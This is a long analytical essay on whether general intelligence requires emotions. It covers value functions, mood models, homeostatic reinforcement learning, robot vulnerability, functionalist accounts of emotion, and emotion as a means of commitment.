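In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever discussed emotions and value functions. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotional processing to a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests and small puzzles, but he felt no sadness or anger. He took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. The case resembles Elliot's, although Damasio's group did not report that Elliot had lost all emotion.

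Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that emotions should correspond to "some kind of a value function thing", but he didn't think machine learning had a great analogy for them, because value functions are not very prominent in current practice. He suggested that emotions may modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded, and that people may need this to be effective in the world. This claim is weaker than saying that emotions are the value function. He also thought that a language model might pick up the same thing from pre-training, its initial training on enormous amounts of text, though he did not find this obvious.

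Patel found it impressive that emotions are so useful while being fairly simple. Sutskever replied that complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a very broad range of situations. He thinks people inherited their emotions mostly from earlier mammals, with a little fine-tuning since, and that they still work in a very different world because they are simple. Emotions also mislead people at times. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant.

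The claim that emotions are simple is disputable. Shame differs from guilt, and envy from jealousy, in ways that many people would struggle to explain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* lists several factors that determine which emotion a reward or punishment produces, including whether it arrives, how intense it is, and whether the person can do anything about it. A touch on the arm can produce very different emotions depending on who is touching. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), which models how people predict each other's emotions, also defines each emotion by several appraisals.

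Sutskever could reply that only the recognition is complicated. Realising that a compliment was an insult takes a lot of social knowledge, but the resulting anger may have only a few fairly standard effects. This seems plausible, but it makes emotion harder to separate from thought. Sutskever illustrates value functions with a chess player who loses a piece and knows, before the game ends, that the move was a mistake. The player had to learn what pieces are worth, so most of the useful information in her dismay comes from her knowledge of chess. A mathematician's sense that a proof is going wrong is similar, and it is hard to say whether it is an emotion or a judgement. If evolution hard-coded anything here, it was probably the general tendency to react to bad news.

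### What "just more slowly" concedes

Later in the interview, Sutskever told Patel that a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that a system can do all the same things without one, "just more slowly". If he is right, a general intelligence does not strictly need a value function. He said developers apparently trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 by scoring only the finished solution and using that score for every step that led to it.

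However, the requirement claim is about workable designs with limited time and energy, so the size of the slowdown matters. In the invented task above, a random chooser facing 100 choices instead of ten would need about 10³⁰ attempts, which no computer could carry out. A system that already gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time would pass the ten-choice task in 35 per cent of attempts and the 100-choice task about once in 38,000. This may be why training on final scores works for language models, which have learned a great deal from text before anyone starts scoring their solutions. Good prior knowledge can partly replace a value function, although less well as the task gets longer.

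Learning slowly also requires many attempts. A company can have a model try the same programming problem thousands of times, but a machine deciding whether to trust a new supplier may get only one chance. It has to estimate how the decision will turn out before it sees the result. That estimate could come from a value function it learned on other decisions, or from reasoning about what the supplier is likely to do.

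Sutskever's concession is about value functions, and his claim about emotion adds a step. A machine could need a value function without needing emotions to modulate it. Chess programs have had something like a value function for decades in the score they give each position. To conclude from Sutskever's remarks that general intelligence requires emotions, one would have to show both that it needs a value function and that only emotions could make that function good enough.

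Sutskever considers it a more fundamental problem that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He said that teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they have a very robust value function and so know immediately how badly they are doing. But he also pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution had no opportunity to prepare them for either. He took this as a sign that people may just have better machine learning, which would be a different advantage from inherited emotions. He was therefore less definite than The Decoder (2025) suggested when it summarised him as saying that humans learn more efficiently, possibly because emotions serve as a value function that enables better generalisation.

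### Mood as momentum

Psychologists have developed a similar idea about moods in more detail. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood is roughly a running average of recent prediction errors. On this view, people are in a good mood when things have recently gone better than they expected, even if things are not going especially well.

Their evidence comes partly from a gambling game. Players chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and rated their happiness after every two or three rounds. Happiness depended more on how results compared with expectations than on total winnings, and recent rounds counted more than earlier ones. The researchers found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played on their phones. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) fitted a similar formula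 to four sets of gambling data. The formula accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in mood ratings in three of them and just under half in the fourth, which came from a clinical sample.

Mood also seems to affect how good the next reward appears. Eldar and colleagues think that this apparent bias has a purpose, which they explain with an animal that feeds on fruit trees. If it rains, every tree may bear more fruit. An animal that learns about each tree separately will be slow to realise this, because a surprise at one tree does not change what it expects from the next. Mood carries the surprise over. With *f* as the strength of mood's influence, the two updates are:

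new value = old value + α × (reward + *f* × mood − old value)

new mood = old mood + α × (reward − old value − old mood)

Suppose the animal expects 10 fruits from each of four trees and finds 20 on each. It starts in a neutral mood, with α at 0.5 and *f* at 1.

| Tree | Fruits found | Mood on arrival | Fruits as perceived | New expectation | New expectation without mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
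| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 18.75 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 8.75 | 28.75 | 19.4 | 15 |

At the second tree, for example, the animal's good mood makes 20 fruits seem like 25, so its expectation rises halfway from 10 to 25. By the fourth tree, one visit brings its expectation close to the actual number of fruits. The same mechanism helps when rewards follow a trend. If fruit becomes more plentiful every day in spring, a good mood pushes expectations up faster, and in autumn a bad mood pushes them down.

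Eldar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only an approximation, but it lets the animal avoid working out how many general causes are affecting the trees, or how strongly. An animal that understood rain could raise its expectations for all four trees after seeing the first. Similarly, a delivery robot could get the benefit of mood without having one by keeping a separate estimate of traffic across the whole city or reading the traffic report.

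Mood can also go wrong in this model. If the animal visits the same four trees again, its expectations rise to between 21 and 22.4 fruits, although each tree still has 20. After its ninth visit, its mood turns slightly negative. The swings are small with these settings, but Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, simulated a learner whose swings never die out. In their version, mood multiplies the reward. *Navigating Uncertainty*, a later study of mood and decision-making, gives the formula. At one setting, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst. Eldar and Niv gave the learner a reward of 10 five hundred times. It soon learned the correct value when mood had no influence, but otherwise its mood and expectations kept swinging up and down. They suggest that something similar may contribute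 to bipolar disorder.

They also tested how mood affected 56 people, who played slot machines for 25-cent rewards before and after a wheel of fortune that won or lost them $7. In a final game, the players chose between machines they had played before the wheel and about equally good ones they had played after it. Among people who reported unstable moods, the winners preferred the machines from after the wheel, and the losers preferred those from before it. People with stable moods showed no such preference.

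That is awkward for the theory, because if the purpose of mood is to adjust how people perceive rewards, people with healthy moods should show the adjustment. Perhaps people with stable moods sensibly ignored the wheel because the slot machines, unlike the fruit trees, had nothing in common to learn about. The study may also have been too small to detect a weak effect. *Misperceiving Momentum* (2024), which tests the theory in bipolar disorder, cites an experiment by Vinckier and colleagues in which mood also changed how people valued possible gains and losses.

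*How mood tunes prediction* offers a rival account of what mood averages. It adapts the theory of Eldar and colleagues to the view that the brain mainly tries to reduce errors in its predictions of what it senses. In this version, a good mood reflects the expectation that the errors are getting smaller. A machine built only to predict, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, could also keep this kind of running average. The average would indicate whether the machine's theories were improving, and a developer could plot it without giving the machine any other feature of a mood.

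### Different emotions for different calculations

One running average cannot account for every emotion, since anger and fear are both unpleasant but have different causes and effects. Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, propose that emotions perform three classes of calculation, which evaluate situations, actions and uncertain prospects. They match particular emotions to particular jobs:

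| Job | Pleasant emotion | Unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating outcomes | Pleasure | Pain |
| Learning to predict outcomes | Happiness | Sadness |
| Using outcomes to guide one's own actions | Contentment | Frustration |
| Using outcomes to influence others' actions | Gratitude | Anger |
| Planning for uncertain outcomes | Desire and hope | Fear and anxiety |

A delivery robot could use a late parcel in several of these calculations. It might lower its forecast for the rest of the day, which corresponds to sadness. If it chose a bad route, it should choose differently next time, which corresponds to frustration. If another robot blocked the pavement, it might be useful to change that robot's behaviour, which corresponds to anger. An engineer would want to keep these calculations separate, because a robot that changed its route after every late parcel would sometimes abandon a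 good route.

The theory is attractive because it explains why people have different emotions, but it is a proposal for organising existing evidence, and its pairings are suspiciously neat. They leave out shame, disgust and grief. The theory also changes the account of mood. In *The computational psychopathology of emotion*, Erdman and Eldar suggest that moods may be sums of successive emotions, so there would be as many kinds of mood as of emotion. Research on bipolar disorder has moved in the same direction. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* (2025) explains that early models often used a single variable, running from depression to mania, and overlooked patients who have symptoms of both at once. Researchers now usually describe mood with two variables.

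If emotions are calculations about reward, feelings should not influence choices beyond what the rewards explain. Parr and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which people chose between pictures that paid small amounts of money. In the first, with 101 people, feelings reflected the reward, the prediction error, and a comparison with what the other picture would have paid. Prediction errors accounted for about half of these effects. But when the researchers asked 191 other people directly how a picture or outcome made them feel, the reward accounted for most of the effects and prediction errors for only 4 per cent. Support for the idea that happiness tracks prediction errors therefore depends partly on how researchers ask people about their feelings.

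The third experiment, with 421 people, separated feelings from rewards. Each round began with a box that showed a $2 win or a $2 loss. The player then chose a picture and had an even chance of getting either the amount in the box or the picture's own result, which was a five-cent gain, a five-cent loss, or nothing. Players who got five cents felt worse if they had just missed a $2 win than if they had escaped a $2 loss. Players didn't know that all the pictures were equally good, and they came to prefer those that had left them feeling better, as well as those that had happened to pay more.

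So feelings seem to have their own influence on what people learn to choose. This fits Sutskever's suggestion that emotions modulate the human value function better than it fits the claim that emotions are the value function. The influence did not help in this game, because escaping a $2 loss was unrelated to the quality of the picture. It might help in ordinary life, where whatever makes people feel better or worse is more often relevant to their choice.

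### Emotions in learning machines

Engineers have been building emotion-like signals into reinforcement learning for some time. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys these systems and classifies them by what sets off the emotions, which emotions they include and what the emotions do. The two main reasons it gives for building them are that they may make learning more efficient and may help social robots interact with people. A robot could serve the second aim without the first if it computed "joy" from its prediction errors but used it only to control a smile. To affect learning, the signal would have to change something such as the reward, the learning rate or how often the robot tries new actions.

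*The pursuit of happiness* (2022) offers some evidence that such a change can help. It simulated agents that judged rewards against their prior expectations and other standards of comparison, much as people do, and found that this sped up learning in a wide variety of environments. It also found that an agent's evaluation of a situation can drift far from the real reward, which causes problems if the agent's standards later change. The faster learning is good evidence that relative judgements are useful to a learning machine, but weaker evidence for emotion, because an agent can subtract an expectation from a reward without any of the other changes that make up an emotion.

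*A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines* (2024) claims to be the first successful attempt to produce a full range of recognisable functional emotions in a machine. It derives them from rewards, punishments and predicted future values, and demonstrates the method in a classic reinforcement learning environment. The emotions can be recognised, which suggests that patterns of reward and value contain much of what people mean by emotion words, but this does not establish that the machine would learn any worse without the emotions.

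Social emotions are harder to produce this way. Li and colleagues point out that a battery level or a win provides a clear score, whereas social and emotional outcomes rarely do. It is also hard to tell which action caused them. A machine that said something tactless on Monday might notice only that a colleague was cooler towards it on Thursday. A value function would be especially useful here, but the lack of clear scores would also make it hard to learn.

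### What a single number leaves out

A climber on an exposed ridge sees a storm a long way off. Her prospects suddenly look worse, so she has a large negative prediction error. If the storm then approaches exactly as she expects, there are no further errors, but she stays afraid, so her fear can't be just a prediction error. It could correspond to the low value of her situation, but a chess program in a losing position also has a low value, and it mostly carries on as before. The climber, by contrast, keeps her attention on the sky and the way down, and she is ready to move.

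*A Formal Valuation Framework for Emotions and Their Control* suggests that emotions may restrict the actions and situations that a person considers, much as de Sousa's filter would. In reinforcement learning, this role is separate from providing the value. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* (2026) illustrates it with Ada, a woman who feels ashamed after an argument. She had planned to watch television, but now her goal is to get rid of the shame. When a walk does not help, she considers drinking, trying another way to calm herself, or going home to work through the argument. A value of −5 would indicate that Ada's situation was bad, but it would not produce these particular options, and a toothache could have the same value.

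Treating emotions as value functions could help explain why grief lasts so long and returns unexpectedly. A woman whose husband dies after a long illness may have expected his death for months, so the death itself need not be a large prediction error. But he was part of thousands of situations, such as breakfast and the drive home, and she may have to relearn what to expect from each of them. A value function outputs only a number, which cannot represent that her grief is about him. She would still miss him if she inherited a fortune in the same week, even though the good and bad news might average out to zero.

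A defender of the theory can reply that a value function never works alone. A robot might have a value of −5 when a car is approaching and again when it has lost a parcel, but it can respond differently because other parts of it represent the car and the parcel. The reply is fair, but it makes the value function only one component of an emotion, alongside those described by Scherer and by Cosmides and Tooby.

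Counting every value function as an emotion would also be a mistake. The short program that could play the Iowa Gambling Task has a very simple value function, and so does a spreadsheet that forecasts profits. Sloman's complaint about calling every preference an emotion would apply here too. Unlike an emotion, a value function also runs all the time, even when nothing important is happening.

A prediction error looks more like an emotion because it responds to an event. Still, a learning program may process thousands of errors a second, and each one usually just adjusts some numbers. If an unusually large error also made the delivery robot stop and learn faster for the next few minutes, the result would be a functional emotion, perhaps alarm. The robot's designers would have to choose to add those effects, since the update rule works without them.

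The update rule also works with any reward. The robot gets ten points for arriving on time because its designers chose that number, whereas many rewards animals learn from, such as food and warmth, matter to them because their bodies need them.

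## Bodies, stakes and felt experience

Some researchers think that a machine without bodily needs has nothing to lose, so it cannot have real emotions and perhaps cannot have real intelligence. Others argue that a machine that feels nothing could not do the mental work that emotions do in people.

### Robots that can come to harm

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that this definition leaves out whose goals they are. A delivery robot works towards the goals of its owner, who keeps it charged and repaired. Man and Damasio argue that in a changing and unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own higher-level goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis. In those with minds, feelings express the state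 of the body and help regulate behaviour, as thirst does when the body is short of water.

Man and Damasio therefore propose robots that their surroundings can damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a paper cut would not harm a metal robot, but a robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened the parts inside. The robot would also have to represent its own condition and connect it with what it perceived in its surroundings. It might learn that broken glass on the pavement often precedes a leak. Internal signals that steered it away from harm would be its equivalent of feelings. In an interview for Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said that robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" to be conscious.

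By this report's definitions, most of these states would be affect but not emotion. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* explains that Damasio separates "homeostatic feelings" from the feelings of emotions. Homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, run continuously and represent how far the body is from its ideal state. Fear would require more, such as a sudden shift of attention when the glass came into view.

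Man and Damasio expect such robots to work better across a range of environments. Engineers cannot write a response for every danger, so a robot concerned with its own survival would have to invent some of its own, and might discover its basic goals and values in doing so. They also think that advanced human thought grew out of the mechanisms that keep the body alive. According to Science News, they see feelings as the missing ingredient in general intelligence. If they are right, a machine with no stake in its own survival could still be an excellent specialist, but it would cope badly with situations nobody had prepared it for.

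The argument from evolution is weak. Bacteria and oak trees also regulate themselves to survive, but very few species can reason about unfamiliar problems, so a stake in survival is not enough to produce intelligence. It may not be necessary either. The need to survive helped produce intelligence in animals, but developers can use other pressures, such as training a machine on millions of problems. Language models became capable this way without having a body to maintain.

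Whether a goal belongs to whoever pursues it is also a difficult question for animals. Rabbits did not choose their will to live, which came from natural selection. If that goal can still belong to a rabbit, it is hard to see why the goal of delivering parcels could not belong to a robot. That goal would also give the robot something to lose, because it could not deliver parcels if it were destroyed.

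### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out mathematically how a system could learn from its own needs. In their version of reinforcement learning, a reward is anything that brings the body closer to its set point, the ideal level of each internal quantity. They call the distance from the set point the "drive", *D*. If *h*\* is the set point for a quantity and *h* is its present level, then:

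*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

reward = *D* before − *D* after

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises. Suppose a robot regulates only its battery, with a set point of 80 per cent, and measures distance in units of ten percentage points. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is the square of the distance. The same 20-point charge then brings quite different rewards:

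| Battery before | Battery after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 25 | 9 | +16 |
| 60% | 80% | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 70% | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 4 | −4 |

At 30 per cent the battery is five units too low, so the drive is 25. Charging to 50 per cent cuts the drive to 9, for a reward of 16. Charging beyond the set point brings a penalty, as overeating would. The robot can use these rewards in the usual update rule for value to learn which streets lead to a charger.

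A second need changes the reward for meeting the first. Suppose the robot's battery is at 60 per cent and its motor is five units from its ideal temperature. The reward for charging to 80 per cent is now only about 0.3 instead of 4, while the reward for bringing the temperature two units closer to ideal is about 15. The more serious problem takes priority under the formula without a separate rule. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to people not playing chess on an empty stomach.

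They also prove that a system that maximises these rewards will keep its deviations from the set point as small as possible over time, provided that it discounts later rewards, giving them less weight. For example, the robot at 60 per cent could charge to 80 straight away and stay there, for rewards of 4 and 0, or run down to 30 first and then charge to 80, for rewards of −21 and +25. Both add up to 4, so without discounting the robot would have no reason to avoid running itself down. If the second reward is given only 90 per cent of its weight, the totals are 4 and 1.5, so the robot charges straight away.

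The theory explains some behaviour that a simple thermostat does not show. Alcohol injections lower an animal's body temperature. When experimenters gave a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents that learned from drive reduction did the same.

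Learning by trial and error is risky when some errors are fatal. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, without knowing which direction was better. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. It rarely took many steps in the same direction before turning back, and every step outwards brought a penalty that made it less likely to take that step again. This depends on the steps being small, and a robot at the top of a staircase can go from undamaged to destroyed in one move.

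Keramati and Gutkin also describe evidence that makes actual vulnerability look less important for learning. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Animals also seek out saccharine, which has no calories. Both happen because the reward depends on an estimate, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth, of how far the food or water will reduce the need. If animals learn from such an estimate, an engineer could give a robot a number that fell with time and rose at chargers, even if running out did it no harm. The robot would learn the same behaviour as one whose existence depended on charging.

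The engineer would also have to pick the set point, *n* and *m*. The designer therefore still sets the machine's goals in homeostatic learning, but specifies what condition the body should be in instead of rewarding particular actions.

### Tests in machines

W. Ross Ashby's "homeostat" was an early self-regulating machine that kept itself stable by adjusting its own settings when disturbed. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* traces it to his 1952 book. Vulnerability is a stronger condition than self-regulation. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines a system as vulnerable when its internal condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. A robot whose processor slowed as its battery ran down would be vulnerable in this sense, because it would get worse at finding a charger as its need for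 one grew.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build such a circle into a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. Every 100 images or so, the network could accept or reject the effect of the latest digit. To decide, it trained copies of itself on recent images at each learning rate and compared their accuracy.

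The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a zero might count as "nine" and vice versa. Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the training data, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. It also did well when stable and unstable periods alternated, though it was slow to lower its learning rate after raising it in the unstable periods.

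These results show that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but they don't show that vulnerability helps. The researchers compared their network only with one whose learning rate was fixed and one whose rate wandered at random. A network that tried a higher and a lower rate every 100 images, and kept whichever worked better, might do just as well without the digits themselves affecting it. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against standard methods that adjust learning automatically. Also, in their published outline of the algorithm, the change in learning rate depends on which digit the network predicts, regardless of which digit it was shown, so misreading a digit would not cause the harm that is supposed to motivate the network.

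Simulated animals better support the idea that needs can produce complex behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes agents whose reward depended only on their internal state, but who learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. It also explains why such an agent might accept a temporary disturbance, as a body does when it runs a fever to clear an infection. Learning to walk to food is a long way from general intelligence, and applications to robots remain largely in the future.

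A robot that wanted to survive could also be dangerous. To address this, Man and Damasio suggest two rules for robots: feel good and feel empathy. A Science News article describes this as a bit optimistic. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) includes simulated agents that can observe a partner's internal state, which it calls cognitive empathy. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, that information alone would not reward an agent for helping, because the partner's hunger is not part of the agent's own drive unless a designer includes it.

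### Affect without genes

Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, thinks that homeostasis leaves out most of what human emotions are about. A robot may "worry" about a low battery, but he traces most social emotions to courtship, status, mating and raising children. Evolution sometimes favours reproduction over survival. Female salmon exhaust themselves to death to reproduce, and some male spiders become food for the female after mating. A robot built to preserve itself would have none of the interests behind jealousy or parental love. Moss concludes that artificial affect without genes and a living body is "affect in name only".

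His main example is Kismet, a social robot designed by Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks. Its artificial disgust was a signal that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. Human disgust evolved to keep toxins out of the digestive system. It works through nausea and gagging, and one bad meal can put a person off a food for life. Kismet has no stomach, and if its job were to clear up animal waste, it would need to approach the waste. Its designers would call this "interest", and successful disposal would count as "joy".

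Breazeal and Brooks defend their robot on functionalist grounds. A functionalist holds that a state is an emotion because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of or where it came from. Breazeal and Brooks accept that robot emotions differ from human ones, but say that robot emotions serve a similar purpose and help a robot function in a complex, unpredictable environment.

Moss is right that disgust involves more than rejecting an unwanted stimulus, which even a spam filter does. But a functionalist account of disgust can include more than rejection. Suppose salt water corrodes a robot's joints, and after one soaking the robot avoids the seafront for good, recoils when it detects salt, treats anything that has touched seawater as contaminated and warns other robots. These responses would serve many of the functions of disgust, but for a robot's needs instead of a person's. The neuroscientist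 Michael Arbib, whom Moss cites with approval, suggests that robots have their own ecological niche, and that "motivational systems" might be a less misleading name for such states.

Genes also explain how human interests arose better than they explain why those interests persist. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and people who never want children still get jealous. A machine could in principle get similar interests from a source other than genes, though few people would want to give it jealousy.

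Moss's argument supports the conclusion that machine intelligence will be different from human intelligence, a much weaker claim than that there will be none. He expects people to benefit from robots' general intelligence but not to share an intellectual world with them. A robot minding children might tell a girl to stop running because running causes falls, while her mother would weigh the risk against the value of play. Moss thinks a robot without bodily emotions would have too many possibilities to evaluate in such cases, and would struggle even to decide whether somebody can eat food dropped on the floor.

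That prediction now looks wrong. Language models can give sensible advice about both cases, because they have learned what people care about from an enormous amount of text. Minding real children would be a harder test. Moss may still be right that machines will lack human interests, because knowing what parents want does not make a machine want it.

### Whether the feeling does any work

The robot that avoids salt water might feel nothing. In *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Megill (2014) examines the objection that machines will be less intelligent than humans because they don't consciously experience emotion. He agrees that emotion contributes to attention and memory, and illustrates this with Baxter, an imagined man without emotions who ignores his wife, forgets their anniversary and cannot recall their wedding day. But he asks whether attention and memory depend on the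 felt part of emotion.

Megill distinguishes four possible positions on that question and rejects one, largely on empirical grounds. The other three all imply that a machine without felt emotions might still have the abilities, even if feelings play an important part in human thinking. He can therefore accept that feelings are useful to people, and only needs to add that something else could serve the same function. For example, Baxter may fail to recognise his wife because he feels nothing when she comes in, but jails can use face-recognition software to check that they are releasing the right prisoner.

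Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires feeling has to name something that a process without feeling could not do. This is difficult because an ability specific enough to test, such as remembering an anniversary, is usually specific enough for an engineer to try to reproduce without feeling.

Acting without being told to may be the best candidate for something that felt experience helps people do. Vaidya discusses blindsight, in which people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still pick up an object there or walk down a hallway. Philosophers often describe this as "access consciousness" without felt experience, because the person can use the information without experiencing it. However, a person with blindsight may reach for a pen only after an experimenter urges them to try. This suggests that experience helps people act on what is in front of them.

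Vaidya replies that felt experience may just be how humans use perception to guide action. A self-driving car can represent the presence of a pedestrian as a probability and brake when that probability is high enough, without anyone prompting it. This is a good counterexample to the idea that perception has to be felt to guide action. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the car's designers chose in advance what it should detect.

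### Anger without the feeling

Vaidya rejects the naïve argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot feel, citing the way people regulate their anger. Suppose a colleague takes credit for a woman's work. She is furious, but she has meditated for years and slows her breathing until her heart rate falls and the feeling fades. She still judges that he wronged her and may act on that judgement next week. Vaidya thinks she is still angry, so neither the feeling nor the bodily arousal can be essential to anger.

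A critic could say that she has passed through a series of different angers, each with its own feeling. Vaidya answers that a new kind of anger would then arise whenever her heart slowed slightly, even if she noticed no difference. Another critic could say that anger with no feeling at all is impossible. Vaidya accepts that his view implies someone with enough training could be angry while completely calm.

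He opposes the claim that anything with emotions must be able to feel. The woman can still feel while she meditates, so her case does not show that something that has never felt anything could be angry. It would also be natural to say that she was angry and now has a grievance. If the judgement no longer affects her attention or her readiness to act, it is not even a functional emotion as defined here.

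Vaidya's account also has odd results for fear. A man on a high bridge may know that it is safe and still tremble. Vaidya says that the man can have the feeling of fear without the emotion, since he judges that there is nothing to fear. The account therefore implies that someone can tremble with this feeling without being afraid, just as it implies that a completely calm person can be angry. Most people would probably reject the theory before accepting these results.

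He admits that anyone who thinks all emotions are essentially feelings can reject his conclusion. He also makes some exceptions, including sympathy, empathy and compassion, which he regards as essentially feelings. So on his view, a machine that felt nothing could be angry but could not follow Man and Damasio's rule about empathy.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that intelligence needs emotion. In Vaidya's account, general intelligence brings access consciousness, which allows a machine to make judgements, including the judgement that somebody has wronged it. Emotion is then a consequence of intelligence, so the account is closer to the by-product claim than to the requirement claim.

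### If only the function is required

Someone who accepts Megill's conclusion can still say that general intelligence requires functional emotions, without claiming that a machine must feel. Much of this weaker claim remains to be proved. The robot that weighed its battery against its temperature set its priorities with a formula that required neither a burst of attention nor a state of readiness. A machine that has to look after itself does need to monitor its condition and act on what it finds. A language model in a data centre, where staff manage the power and cooling, may not need even that.

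A defender of felt emotion could also argue that the feeling and the function are the same thing. Any machine with a state that did everything fear does would then feel fear, without its designers having to add the feeling separately. The defender would still have to show that a general intelligence needs such a state.

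## Loyalty: whether commitment needs an emotion behind it

Loyalty keeps an agent committed to a person or a promise when it would gain by leaving. A nurse is loyal if she turns down a better-paid job in the middle of a patient's illness, but not if she stays because no other job pays as well. Pfister and Böhm, in *The multiplicity of emotions*, count commitment as one of four functions of emotion in decision-making, along with providing information about pleasure and pain, speeding up choices and directing attention. A general intelligence that worked with people would probably need some kind of loyalty. According to Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, commitments make people willing to rely on each other, which helps to sustain jobs, money and marriage.

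### The stolen briefcase

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that anger, guilt and love solve "commitment problems", which calculated self-interest cannot solve. In these problems, people do better if they can bind themselves to an action they will later want to avoid.

In one of his examples, Smith is thinking of stealing a briefcase from Jones. Suppose, for illustration, that the briefcase is worth $200 and Jones would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. Once the briefcase is gone, a calculating Jones will do nothing, because recovering it would cost $100 more than it is worth. Smith can work this out, so he steals it. An angry Jones would go to court whatever the cost. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones doesn't lose any earnings.

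| Jones's temperament | What Smith expects | What Smith does | Cost to Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Jones will do nothing | Steals | $200 |
| Angry | Jones will go to court | Leaves it | $0 |
| Angry | Jones will do nothing | Steals | $300 |
| Calculating | Jones will go to court | Leaves it | $0 |

Even a small chance that Jones will go to court can deter Smith. If a conviction would be as bad for Smith as losing $5,000, theft stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 200/5,200, or about 4 per cent. But Jones's anger deters Smith only if Smith recognises it. If he doesn't, staying calm would have left Jones $100 better off.

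The last row of the table is a difficulty for Frank, because a calm man who only looks angry gets the same protection without the drawbacks of anger. Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake. His example, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), is blushing, which may embarrass a liar but is an advantage where people need to trust each other. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, an otherwise admiring review, Collins (2012) doubts that faking is so hard, because many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Richard Nixon hoped to benefit from a display of this kind with what he called the Madman Theory, which was meant to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war.

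Guilt can make a promise credible, as anger can make a threat credible. Suppose an investor can give a partner $10, which the partner will turn into $30, and the partner promises to return half. A calculating partner would keep all $30, so the investor keeps her $10 and both miss out on a profit. A partner who would feel too guilty to keep the money gets the investment, if the investor can recognise him. If she can't tell honest partners from dishonest ones, she should invest only when more than two-thirds of them are honest, because only then will she get back more than $10 on average.

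Love also helps people stay with a partner who becomes a burden. An article in Prospect describes a female bird that deserts a wounded mate for a healthy one, which is sensible but looks heartless to people. Human emotions discourage such desertion, and the article argues that people gain in the long run because their marriages survive bad times. If love is a lasting attitude, as Scherer holds, then loyalty is that attitude, and emotions such as guilt help enforce it.

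### What carries over to a machine

Machines can face commitment problems too. If a delivery robot abandoned every parcel that wasn't worth the time to defend, thieves would soon learn to stand in its way.

Frank's explanation of why people solve such problems with emotions applies less well to machines. As Collins explains it, people give too much weight to the present, and evolution corrected this by adding a second tendency that counteracts the first. Suppose cheating a customer brings in $100 now but loses $30 of business a year for ten years. Someone who values each year at 90 per cent of the year before puts the lost business at about $176 and stays honest. Someone who values each year at half the year before puts it at about $30 and cheats, unless the guilt would outweigh the $70 he still gains. If a machine discounted the future too steeply, an engineer could change its discount rate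 instead of adding guilt.

Patience doesn't keep an agent honest when nobody will ever find out, because cheating then loses it no future business. An agent that recalculates at that moment whether to keep its promise will cheat. People find it hard to stop recalculating, but guilt changes the result in favor of keeping the promise. A machine could keep its promise without guilt if it were programmed never to reconsider.

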